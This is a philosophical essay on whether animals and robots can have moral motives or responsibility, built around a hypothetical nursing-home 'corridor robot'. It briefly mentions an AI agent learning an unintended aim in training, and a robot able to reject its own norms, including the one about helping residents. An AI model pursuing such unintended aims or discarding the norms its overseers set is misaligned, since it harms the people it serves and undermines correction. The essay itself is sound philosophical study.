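In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that a creature can act for moral reasons without being able to think about them. His main example, as Fitzpatrick recounts it, is Myshkin, a character based on the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels what seems to be compassion when others suffer, and acts to relieve their suffering. But he can't ask whether this feeling is the right one to have. Rowlands thinks we shouldn't praise or blame him, since he lacks that kind of control. Still, other people's suffering causes his compassion, and he is trying to relieve that suffering, so it would be strange to deny that his motive is moral.

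Rowlands calls such a being a moral subject, meaning that it at least sometimes acts for moral reasons but isn't responsible for what it does. A moral agent both acts for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does.

The encyclopedia explains the idea with a rat that saves a companion from drowning. The companion's distress spreads to the rat, as one baby's crying sets off another's, and gives it an urge to help. Because this happens reliably when another rat is in distress, the feeling carries information about the other rat. The companion's distress is bad, and the rat helps because of it, so the rat is responding to something morally important even though it has never thought that distress is bad. A rat that freed its companion by stumbling against a lever would not be responding to the companion's distress.

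The same account applies to bad motives. Duane could have had a bad motive for attacking Lola without deserving blame. Rowlands illustrates this with the case of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler in Merseyside in 1993. They were too young for full responsibility, but they admitted planning to kill a child, and he thinks their motives were plainly evil.

A sceptic can object that Rowlands has described only a well-placed mechanism. A fall detector in a nursing home reliably responds to falls by calling a nurse, but nobody thinks it does so for a moral reason, and the rat may just be a more complicated detector.

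Rowlands's opponents usually say that animals lack the control that moral motives require. On his account of their reasoning, a motive is moral only if it makes sense to say that its owner should follow or resist it. That makes sense only if the owner has control over the motive, which requires being able to scrutinise it. The rat can't scrutinise its urge to help, so they conclude that the urge is not a moral motive.

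He attacks the link between scrutiny and control. If the rat could examine its urge, the examining would be another event in its mind, and we could ask what gives the rat control over that event. If the answer is more examining, the same question comes up again. If the rat can control its examining without further scrutiny, it's unclear why it needed scrutiny to control the original urge.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a second layer of thought produces control just by being there, but it doesn't show that the first layer is good enough. A sceptic could conclude that neither layer provides the control that morality needs, and Fitzpatrick notes that Rowlands himself takes seriously the possibility that the authority of moral reasons is an illusion. The reply also doesn't distinguish the rat from the fall detector, so Rowlands has to rely on the rat having a feeling that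 moves it.

Beth Dixon, who argues in the tradition of Aristotle, thinks that feeling isn't enough either, because moral compassion includes judging whether the feeling is properly directed. A toddler who tries to pull the nurse away while she gives his sister an injection is moved by real distress, but he misjudges what to do. Rowlands can accept this and still hold that the toddler is right to respond to his sister's pain, because the pain is bad even though something he can't understand outweighs it.

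Other philosophers think Rowlands concedes too much to his opponents. On one well-known view of responsibility, people deserve gratitude or resentment depending on whether they act from good or ill will. An elephant that helps an ailing matriarch out of concern for her seems to show good will, even if it has no idea of duty. According to the encyclopedia, several recent writers use this view to argue that such animals can deserve moral credit, which would make it hard to distinguish moral subjects from moral agents.

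The corridor robot could meet Rowlands's reliability condition if it helps because of how the resident is faring, as the welfare robot did, and not merely to avoid a collision. Its lack of emotion might not exclude it, because Rowlands allows that "cold" reasoning can also lead to moral action, though he thinks probably only humans are capable of it.

It is unclear whether any state of the robot is a motive. The encyclopedia reports a general assumption that a mindless automaton can't be a moral creature, however well it behaves. Everyone in the dispute about rats assumes that rats have minds. So Rowlands's argument implies only that, if the robot has motives, its inability to reflect on them doesn't stop them from being moral.

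### Self-government or a second program

Engineers could give the corridor robot something that looks like reflection. Suppose it gains 5 points for going to someone when bystanders seem worried. A resident drops into a chair on purpose, and her visitors gasp. She is in no danger, so her welfare makes no difference to the scores. The robot scores going to her at 6 + 5 = 11 and continuing at 10, so it is about to go to her.

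Before the robot moves, a second program checks what decided the result. This program contains the norm that other people's approval is no reason to act, so it removes the 5 points and compares the options again. Continuing now wins 10 to 6, and the robot leaves her alone. This program comes closer to Korsgaard's question than the robot constitutions do, because it checks the reasons for a proposed action, while they check whether the action is acceptable.

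Even so, a simple mind can compare something with a standard and correct it. De Waal (2014) notes that a spider repairs a damaged web as if it had a template of how the web ought to look, and he thinks it unclear whether such animals feel any obligation. The robot's template is for its own motives rather than a web, but having a template doesn't by itself show that the robot feels any obligation.

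Korsgaard also requires the norm to be the agent's own. 3:AM Magazine's *Treating People as Ends in Themselves* summarises the Kantian idea that we have an obligation only if we ourselves recognise something as a law, and so in effect command ourselves to follow it. The second program never evaluates whether approval is a bad reason. It applies its norm just as the first program applies *w*.

A third program could examine the norm, but it would need its own standard, and so would a fourth. This repeats Rowlands's point about control. It is awkward for Korsgaard too, because people also judge their standards by other standards, which they take for granted at least for the moment.

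The important difference may be whether an agent can question the standards it checks its actions against. A nurse who follows the rule "never touch a resident without asking" can question it when a resident is about to fall, decide that it doesn't apply, and catch him. She can later question the standard she used to make that exception. A robot with a fixed norm can't do either, and its checking can fairly be called "a second program".

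If a robot could question any of its norms, give up the ones it couldn't defend and act accordingly, the description would prove much less. It would identify what the robot uses to reflect, just as "a second set of neurons" might identify what the nurse uses. Korsgaard could still ask whether the robot accepts its conclusions as reasons or only computes them, and adding another layer wouldn't settle that question.

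A nursing home might not want a robot that can reject any norm, because it could reject the one about stopping for residents. Vanderelst and Winfield advised manufacturers to prevent users from adjusting a robot's ethics, and the home would have similar reasons to prevent the robot from adjusting them itself.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Fitzpatrick thinks that much of the dispute about animals is over how to use the word "moral". He imagines the main parties agreeing about every capacity, including which animals feel sympathy, which enforce rules against rough play, and which can judge that a punishment is deserved. Some would still call the animals moral and others only proto-moral, and no experiment could show who was right.

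He compares this with the question of whether vervet monkeys have a language. The monkeys have alarm calls but nothing like human grammar. Linguists can reserve "language" for systems with such grammar if that suits their work, but that choice wouldn't show that the monkeys lack *real* language.

Kitcher has been placed on both sides of the dispute. Fitzpatrick groups him with de Waal, who finds the beginnings of morality in other apes, while the encyclopedia lists him with Korsgaard among those who see a break between humans and other animals. Either classification is reasonable, because Kitcher thinks that altruism is older than ethics and that ethics needed something new.

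However, the dispute Fitzpatrick considers verbal is between researchers who treat morality as a biological phenomenon and argue about how much of it to include, not between Korsgaard and Rowlands. Those two are asking whether something can be a reason *for* a creature that can't consider it as one. Their answers depend on what gives moral reasons their authority. Korsgaard thinks it comes from reflection itself, while Rowlands thinks it comes from the good and bad features of situations, such as suffering. Fitzpatrick does think there is "something fishy" about defining moral motivation to fit one's theory of value, since anything that doesn't fit then can't count as moral.

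He recommends asking about particular capacities instead. One can ask whether the corridor robot detects distress, whether its choice depends on it, whether it can correct itself by a rule and whether it can revise the rule. Two engineers who agreed on all the answers could still argue about whether to call the robot proto-moral, but they would only be choosing a label. If they disagreed about whether it wants or feels anything, they would be disagreeing about the robot itself.

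### Where the comparison with animals fails

Rowlands's rat is distressed when its companion is in trouble. The corridor robot represents a resident's likely fall as −8, and nothing suggests that this is unpleasant for it. Someone could therefore accept everything Rowlands says about rats and still deny that the robot has a moral motive.

Helpful behaviour is also weaker evidence of concern in a robot than in an animal. When a chimpanzee hugs the loser of a fight, the resemblance to human comforting suggests a similar motive, because chimpanzees and people inherited similar brains from common ancestors. The robot holds out an arm because engineers built it to, and it would look helpful whether or not it felt anything like concern.

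In other ways, a robot may have more than an ape does. De Waal thinks apes lack moral systems partly because they have no explicit teachings about the good of the community. A robot can have a written constitution and cite the relevant rule. It would then have something from the upper levels of de Waal's account of morality without the sympathy at the base, so a scale made for animals has no obvious place for it.

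Finally, the rat's goals came from natural selection rather than a designer, so it isn't carrying out anyone's wishes when it opens the door. The corridor robot, by contrast, stops for residents because a manufacturer wanted it to. Dogs are a partial exception among animals, because people bred them for their temperament and trained some of them to guide the blind. Still, few owners would say that their dog's devotion belongs to the breeder.

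## The objection that the robot is merely programmed

Many people would say that the corridor robot steadied the resident only because someone programmed it to. That is true, and it can seem to settle the matter. But "merely programmed" can mean at least four things:

- The robot's behaviour is determined, so it couldn't have done anything else.
- Its ends came from someone else.
- It can't revise those ends.
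- It follows rules without responding to reasons.

Calling a robot "merely programmed" can mean that its actions are determined, that its goals came from its manufacturer, or that it cannot revise those goals. One of these can be true without the others. A robot that chose its actions by rolling dice would not be determined, but it would still have its manufacturer's goals. A nurse may have got most of her goals from her parents and still be able to revise them.

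### Would it help if the robot weren't determined?

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, bases her objection on freedom. She lists five conditions that philosophers commonly place on an action. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". It moves its body. Its mental states cause the movement, the movement has an effect in the world, and the effect helps or harms someone. She grants that computers plausibly meet every condition except the first. She argues that even if we described a computer as having beliefs and desires, it would have no intending to act, because that arises from freedom.

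Johnson's example is John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her and have a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson attributes the difference to John's intention to act, which he formed freely. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

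Some computers are non-deterministic too. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether they are non-deterministic in the way that people are. But that means we can't rule out that they are, so her reply doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

Randomness alone wouldn't improve the robot. With *w* = 1, continuing scores 2 and helping scores 6. Suppose an engineer adds a random number between −5 and 5 to the score for continuing. Continuing now scores higher than helping whenever the number is above 4, so the robot lets one in ten stumbling residents fall. Its behaviour is no longer determined, but nobody would call it freer, and it gives worse care.

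Determinism doesn't distinguish the robot from the nurse either. Nobody has shown that human decisions escape it, and residents thank the nurse without knowing whether hers do. Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if everything they do is determined, provided their actions come about in the right way. Incompatibilists deny this, but if they are right and the universe is deterministic, neither the robot nor the nurse is responsible for helping.

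### Ends from a manufacturer and ends from a mother

The objection that the robot's goals came from someone else seems more promising. Johnson illustrates it with a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended that death. Still, she thinks it is a mistake to treat the mine like a falling rock, because people designed it to explode and chose where to bury it. On her account, designer, artefact and user act together. She therefore calls computers moral entities, meaning that they belong to the moral world and rocks don't, but she denies that they are moral agents on their own. On this view, the corridor robot's help would come from the manufacturer, the nursing home and the machine acting together.

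The usual answer is that people didn't choose their original ends either. Evolution made them dislike pain and grow fond of their children, and parents and teachers shaped many of their other ends. A nursing school trains a nurse and a hospital puts her on a ward, but people still consider her kindness her own, rather than just a part of the school's or the hospital's.

Hakli and Mäkelä try to answer this reply in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They point out that critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that a robot has all the capacities critics might ask for, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible for what it does, because of how it acquired these capacities.

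They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, the difference must lie in their histories.

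Hakli and Mäkelä treat the kind of cause that produced someone's values as decisive, and they consider engineering a robot's character more like brainwashing Beth than bringing up a child. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that a robot that can't be a moral agent also can't share responsibility in a human-robot team.

But the dean destroyed values that Beth already had, whereas setting the robot's *w* did not override any earlier values. Mele answers by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values and no ability to get rid of them. He would call those values compelled, even though the agent had no earlier self to bypass. Whether he is right depends on what one thinks of agents that were designed from the start.

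### Ernie and Professor Plum

Mele's zygote argument is about such an agent. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms will bring it about. She arranges atoms that way to form a zygote in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event as Diana planned.

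Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for this act. The argument's next premise is that his zygote doesn't differ in any way that matters from an ordinary one in a deterministic universe. In both cases, earlier events outside the adult's control determine everything he will do. So if Ernie isn't responsible, nobody in such a universe is.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

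1. Neuroscientists directly control Plum's brain as he deliberates. They make his reasoning selfish, and he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. Decades later, this leads him to the same decision.
3. Nobody has tampered with Plum's brain, but his family and community trained him strictly to be selfish when he was too young to resist or change what they were doing.
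4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same selfish reasoning.

In Pereboom's cases, Plum is never in the grip of an irresistible desire, and he can often regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him directly. He argues that it can't matter whether they intervened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He finds no relevant difference between the other neighbouring cases either, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible even after an ordinary upbringing.

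The corridor robot resembles the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the beginning of his life, and the nurse resembles the Plum with the ordinary upbringing. If Pereboom is right, the robot is no less responsible than the nurse, but only because neither is responsible. A compatibilist can reverse the argument. If the ordinary Plum is responsible, and neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, the programmed Plum is responsible too.

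Someone who wants to credit the nurse but not the robot has to find a difference between programming and upbringing. The most plausible one is that children can resist or revise the ends they are given. A mother who tells her son to share has to work with what he already cares about, and he may decide at fifteen that she was wrong. Pereboom excludes this from his case of strict training, which makes it closer to programming than most childhoods are. But a robot could in principle also resist or revise the ends it is given.

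### Does an agent's history matter?

Harry Frankfurt thought that an agent's moral responsibility depends only on the agent's present structure. People have desires about their desires. A nurse at the end of a long shift wants both to go home and to stay with a frightened resident, and she may want the second desire to be the one that moves her. If it is, she identifies with it and is responsible for staying, wherever the two desires came from. "It is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts," Frankfurt wrote, in a passage that Gudmunsen quotes. He accepted that a manipulator could create a morally free agent.

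The corridor robot fails Frankfurt's test because it has no attitude towards its own *w*. Being designed does not itself make the robot fail, since it would pass if an engineer managed to build in the missing structure.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza add a historical condition. On their account, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons and be the agent's own. A person makes the process her own by coming to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly hold to account. Hypnosis and brainwashing bypass this step, which explains why Beth isn't responsible.

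Fischer treats design differently from brainwashing, so he doesn't have to side with Hakli and Mäkelä about robots. According to Gudmunsen, Fischer thinks that Plum doesn't act from a mechanism of his own if neuroscientists control him as an adult. But he thinks Plum can do so if they programmed him at the start of life, because their giving him his way of reasoning doesn't imply that it isn't his. A robot has also had its way of reasoning from the start, so one can think that history matters without thinking that a designed agent has the wrong history.

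Unlike Fischer, Gudmunsen thinks Plum and Ernie are not autonomous, but he also rejects the view that design always rules out autonomy. He requires that the "causal source" of an autonomous agent's action not be something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier cause with the most stable connection to the action, meaning the connection that would hold in the widest range of circumstances.

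Whatever the lighting or the day of the week, the corridor robot stops for stumbling residents if the manufacturer sets *w* to 1 and carries on if the manufacturer sets it to 0. The manufacturer's choice is therefore probably the causal source of the robot's help. A nurse's mother may have taught her to be kind, but the effect of that lesson depended on the nurse's temperament, her friends and what she made of it, so her mother is less likely to be the causal source of her help.

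Gudmunsen can reply to the comparison with evolution that evolution isn't an agent, so people whose actions originate in evolution can still be autonomous. This is also why he would rather evolve artificial agents than design them in the usual way.

The philosopher Gary Watson doubted that the difference between agents and natural forces could matter so much. He argued that if another person's plan can take away my freedom by determining what I do, so can nature by determining the same thing. One can test this by imagining two identical corridor robots, one given *w* = 1 by an engineer and the other given the same value by a random number generator. Gudmunsen allows that random design could preserve autonomy, so the second robot might be more independent of its makers. But nobody would think it was kinder to the resident than the first. If the robots' histories matter here, they seem to affect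 how independent the robots are.

### Ends that nobody can give up

Hakli and Mäkelä don't require the source of a compelled value to be an agent. They follow Mele in asking whether someone can "shed" a value, that is, get rid of or greatly weaken it. They imagine a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, reflects on his life, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

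The corridor robot can't shed its values, because nothing in its program lets it consider whether *w* should be lower. The objection is therefore correct about the robot as it stands. But people can't shed all their values either. A nurse can't decide to stop minding pain, and she may be unable to stop loving her son. If a value can be compelled without an agent compelling it, then evolution has compelled these, and she doesn't love her son autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can shed enough of their other values, but then the robot's problem is that it can't revise enough of its own, and better engineering might change that.

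Giving a robot the power to reflect might not be enough. Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Chomanski on artificial servants whose programmers make them find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. Such a servant might be able to reflect on its desires and still find it nearly impossible to choose another career, because it would judge every alternative by the values it already had. Beth approved of her new life for the same reason. An agent's endorsement of its values is therefore weak evidence of independence if whoever installed the values could also have installed the endorsement.

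### When the robot learns its ends

Few engineers now write out everything a robot does. A robot may instead learn from rewards or examples to stop for residents, in ways nobody on the project predicted. It is then less obvious that the robot is only carrying out someone's instructions.

Johnson thinks the objection holds even if the machine learns. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and improves with practice, until its designer no longer knows exactly how it does so. She argues that the program still learns as someone programmed it to learn, so the designer has merely taken a risk. That is a good reason to keep holding the designer accountable, but a weaker reason to deny that anything new has happened, because a child also learns through abilities she didn't choose.

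Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot with no goal would do nothing, not even learn, so its designers must give it something to pursue, such as a reward to maximise. They treat this reward function as a value that the robot can't discard and that shapes whatever it learns later.

An agent can learn an aim in training that nobody intended, as the coin-seeking agent of Langosco and colleagues did. Hakli and Mäkelä can't say that such an agent is pursuing the aim its designers gave it. The new aim still isn't the agent's own achievement, because it came from an accident of training, and the agent may not be able to revise it any more easily than a value someone typed in.

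Some developers want the values they train into a system to be more than imposed rules. Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) in training its language model, Claude, and the document describes the character the company hopes Claude will have. It generally favours judgement over strict rules, and defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons for its rules well enough to construct the rules itself, and ideally to agree with them.

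One argument for this approach is that training an AI on narrow rules can teach it the wrong lesson. Anthropic fears that if Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about people.

The company also ranks human oversight above ethics for now. It wants Claude not to undermine appropriate attempts to correct its dispositions, even when Claude is confident it is right, because training is imperfect and could have left Claude with bad values it doesn't recognise. Anthropic thinks a good person in Claude's position would accept this.

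The two aims are compatible. A new surgeon can care about her patients and still accept that a senior colleague may stop an operation. But unlike the colleague, a developer can change what a model cares about by retraining it. And if Claude agreed with its constitution, its agreement would be hard to interpret for the same reason as Beth's. The constitution describes what Anthropic is trying to achieve, and the company warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

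### Sampling, choosing and responding to reasons

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this variation isn't choice, though it can look like it.

Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot's model has to name an action in one word, and gives "help" 70%, "call" 20% and "continue" 10%. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the program spreads its draws. To apply a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 100%.

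| Temperature | "Help" | "Call" | "Continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

Keshet is right that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the robot draws its words, would only make the robot less predictable. It would not give the robot more freedom of choice, so drawing a word is not the same as choosing.

Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models' outputs are like the thermometer's reading, and he concludes that the models lack the kind of free will that responsibility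 requires.

However, the random draw may be the wrong place to look for a choice. Suppose the probability of "help" rose from 5% to 70% when the resident stumbled. Any response to her danger happened in the calculation of that probability, before the draw. Keshet would say that this calculation reflects only statistical patterns in language, because training teaches a model to predict the next token in human text. That describes the first stage of training well, but developers commonly then use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Its training therefore involves more than prediction, though this doesn't show that the model understands anything.

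Keshet considers the compatibilist reply that free will requires only a suitable kind of cause, usually one that responds to reasons. He accepts this standard but denies that language models meet it. He argues that they don't recognise reasons as reasons, and that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either claim as binding. People are inconsistent about promises too, but they can usually notice it and feel some pressure to choose. Whether a model can do something similar is partly a question for experiments, and can't be answered by looking at how it samples its words.

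Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. He replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This works against someone who infers a mind from good answers alone, but functionalists also care about how the states inside a system interact. Keshet would need a different reply to a functionalist who claimed to have found the right organisation inside the model.

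Gudmunsen separates responding to reasons from autonomy. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine that stores a vast number of situations together with what a human did in each. In a new situation, it finds a stored one that is alike in the relevant ways and does what the human did. He thinks the machine responds adequately to moral reasons, because it acts differently whenever a morally relevant fact is different. But it isn't autonomous, because it always defers to someone else's judgement.

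Gudmunsen compares the robot to Eleanor, a character invented by the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, but when a trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong, she believes it without further thought. Hills would say that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, and Gudmunsen notes that someone like her might fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. He suggests that many systems that learn from human feedback or human text may be deferring in much the same way. He and Keshet would both deny that such systems are responsible, but Keshet's reason, if correct, also counts against their having a moral motive.

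### An owner who can reset *w*

The comparison with human upbringing leaves one clear difference between the corridor robot and the nurse. If the nursing home wants the robot to deliver more linen, someone can change *w* from 1 to 0.4 overnight. Continuing then scores 6.8 and helping 6, so in the morning the robot leaves the resident to fall. A manager who wants the nurse to care less about the residents can threaten her or offer her a bonus, but he can't directly reduce her concern without having her brainwashed, as Beth was.

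That makes the robot much less independent than the nurse, but it doesn't show that the robot had no motive before the change. In Mele's story, Beth really values philosophy after the brainwashing, and the dispute is about whether she is autonomous and can take credit or blame for her work. Similarly, Plum has a selfish motive for murder in all four of Pereboom's cases, wherever the selfishness came from. So even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about the robot's history, it could still be what Rowlands calls a moral subject, which acts on moral motives without being responsible. Of the four complaints, only the claim that the robot follows rules without responding to reasons counts directly against its having a moral motive.

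The owner's power would be relevant to the robot's motive if the robot helped residents *because* the owner wanted it to. One could test this by leaving *w* unchanged and telling the robot, in a form it can use, that the owner no longer cares whether residents fall. If the robot stopped helping, it would be like the nurse who loses interest when she learns that her supervisor doesn't care. If it kept helping, the owner would have to change the robot itself to make it stop.

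## Acting for moral reasons

A robot that keeps helping residents after its owner has stopped caring isn't helping in order to please the owner, but that doesn't show that its motive is good. An act has moral worth if it is right and the agent does it for the right reason, and philosophers since Kant have disagreed about what that reason is.

### Kant's shopkeeper and his sympathetic helper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because honesty is good for business. Kant agrees that the shopkeeper does the right thing but denies that his action has moral worth. The shopkeeper wants profit, and he might overcharge a child to get it if nobody would find out.

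Kant's sympathetic helper has no selfish purpose and simply enjoys making other people happy. Kant thinks the helper deserves praise and encouragement, but that his help has no moral worth, because an inclination to help leads to right acts only when the circumstances happen to be favourable. The philosopher Barbara Herman illustrates this with someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and whose sympathy could easily lead him to help a thief.

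The inclination to help can also fade. Kant imagines the helper so overcome by his own grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. If he then makes himself help because it is his duty, Kant thinks his act has genuine moral worth for the first time.

The look-alike robot that helped in order to please bystanders resembles the shopkeeper. The corridor robot is closer to the sympathetic helper, because it responds to how the resident is faring rather than to anything she can do for it. It may not enjoy helping, but it has both of his weaknesses. If a thief staggered down the corridor carrying a resident's television, the robot would hold out an arm to steady him. And when the manager raised the value of the laundry, the robot stopped helping, as the man did in his grief, but unlike him it had no sense of duty to make it help anyway.

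A rule against passing by people in danger would make the robot more reliable. Kant would still want the robot to obey the rule because it recognised it as binding, which requires something like Korsgaard's normative self-government. León's *Kant and the Question of Moral Judgment* concludes on Kantian grounds that machines' actions are amoral because human programmers determine their ends. Jo's *Can AI Will?* argues that a moral agent must be able to ascribe desires to itself. On this view, the robot would have to recognise an inclination to carry on with the linen as its own before it could ask whether to act on it.

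### Being moved by what makes the act right

Arpaly (*Moral Worth*, 2002) agrees with Kant about the shopkeeper but explains the case differently. She imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive reliably leads to right actions. The shopkeeper would then always charge fair prices, but he still wouldn't deserve moral credit. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so chooses a great novel but not for anything that makes it great. If she is right, the corridor robot can't earn moral credit just by reliably acting rightly.

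On Arpaly's account, an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Steadying the resident is right because she would otherwise be hurt. A nurse who steadies her for that reason deserves credit, even if the nurse never thinks about duty. Kant's sympathetic helper also deserves credit, as long as he helps because other people need it and not because he enjoys helping. Markovits (2010) defends a similar account in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, on which the agent's reasons for acting must match the reasons that justify the act.

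Markovits thinks this account is an argument against utilitarianism, because together they have implausible implications. If helping is right only because it produces the most happiness overall, a nurse who thinks only of the resident isn't motivated by what makes her action right. By this account, the corridor robot might do better than the nurse, since it adds the errand and the resident's welfare into one total. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to give up either utilitarianism or this account of moral worth.

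Arpaly argues that wanting to do the right thing isn't enough to act for moral reasons. She imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks there is nothing generally wrong with killing people but that it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. He wants to do what is right and does, but Tamara's being Jewish isn't what makes it wrong to kill her. A robot that has learned to steady only people with walking frames has a similar problem. It does the right thing when a resident with a frame stumbles, but the frame isn't why she needs help.

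Arpaly also thinks people deserve more credit the more deeply they care. She contrasts a woman who helps others even through severe depression with a woman who donates on a Sunday morning because a charity phones and her credit card is near the bed. Both act for moral reasons, but it would take much less to stop the second woman. For the same reason, Arpaly doesn't think Kant's grieving man must switch from sympathy to duty, since he may just care a great deal.

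One can calculate what it would take to stop the corridor robot. Helping scores 6, and continuing scores its task value minus 8*w*, so the robot helps as long as:

task value of continuing < 6 + 8*w*

With *w* = 1, the robot leaves the resident once the laundry is worth more than 14 points. With *w* = 2, the limit is 22. This makes *w* look like a measure of how deeply the robot cares, but Arpaly mentions two other signs of concern. People who care about something notice it more, as a bird lover notices a bird on the roof, and it affects their emotions. Raising *w* doesn't make the camera better at spotting a stumble. A designer could let the robot slow down for a second look when it was unsure, but that wouldn't give it emotions. Arpaly treats these only as signs, so the lack of one is evidence against concern but doesn't rule it out.

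A single weight also leaves out the distinction between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. The risk to a nurse's back can justify her in not catching a very heavy resident, but it doesn't require her to stand aside. The robot's scores only rank actions. If an agent's motives must match moral reasons in strength as well as content, it is unclear how a single number could match both a reason's strength in requiring an act and its strength in justifying one.

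### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak and might as well stay bad.

Huck does the right thing while believing it is wrong, so if moral worth requires acting from duty, he seems to deserve no credit. Whether that is a problem for Kant depends on what stopped Huck. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was just too soft-hearted to bear seeing a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that, if so, Huck would deserve no credit. If a mere instinct held him back, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he wouldn't be acting for a reason.

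Arpaly prefers another reading. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing how much Jim is like him, and he begins to treat Jim as a friend, even apologising to him, to his own surprise. If Huck can't turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person, he is responding to what makes helping Jim right, though he would never put it that way.

The novel doesn't fit Arpaly's reading perfectly. In the final chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate games while Jim is a prisoner, which is an odd way to treat someone he sees as a person. But Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the one she describes could exist.

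Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Arpaly's Huck doesn't know that his act is right. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* defends Kant by arguing that Huck acts from duty, because he is implicitly committed to the principle that we must respect people's humanity. This reading makes Huck's case compatible with Kant, but it makes duty harder to distinguish from Arpaly's responsiveness to reasons.

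Another objection is that someone like Huck does the right thing only by accident. His friendship might have led him to hide Jim even if Jim had been a murderer. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals to conditional reasons in reply. For instance, Jim's need could be a reason to hide him, provided that his pursuers have no just claim on him. If Huck's motive included that condition, he wouldn't hide a murderer, and his doing the right thing by hiding Jim would be less of an accident.

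A robot that grabbed any tall object that tipped over, even a coat stand, would be like Bennett's Huck. The corridor robot is closer to Arpaly's Huck, because its choice depends on the harm it expects the resident to suffer. But Huck has come to know Jim as a person, while the robot only represents a likely fall as a number. The robot also has no moral beliefs, so it can't go against its conscience to help someone, as Huck does.

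### Caring about people or about doing right

Philosophers distinguish between caring about morality *de re* and *de dicto*. Someone who cares *de re* cares about the things that in fact matter morally, such as whether people get hurt, while someone who cares *de dicto* cares about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, suggests a way to tell caring about morality *de dicto* from caring about it *de re*. Diana cares in the first way and Deirdre in the second. Suppose a clever book persuades both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

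One could try something similar with two robots, one that follows a written constitution and one that has no constitution and *w* = 1. If an engineer adds a rule to the constitution that touching a resident is always wrong, the first robot will let a resident fall, while the second will go on helping. But the first robot isn't quite like Diana. She wants to know what is really right, so she would give up the book if she found out it was mistaken. A robot that only checks its actions against a document has no such aim.

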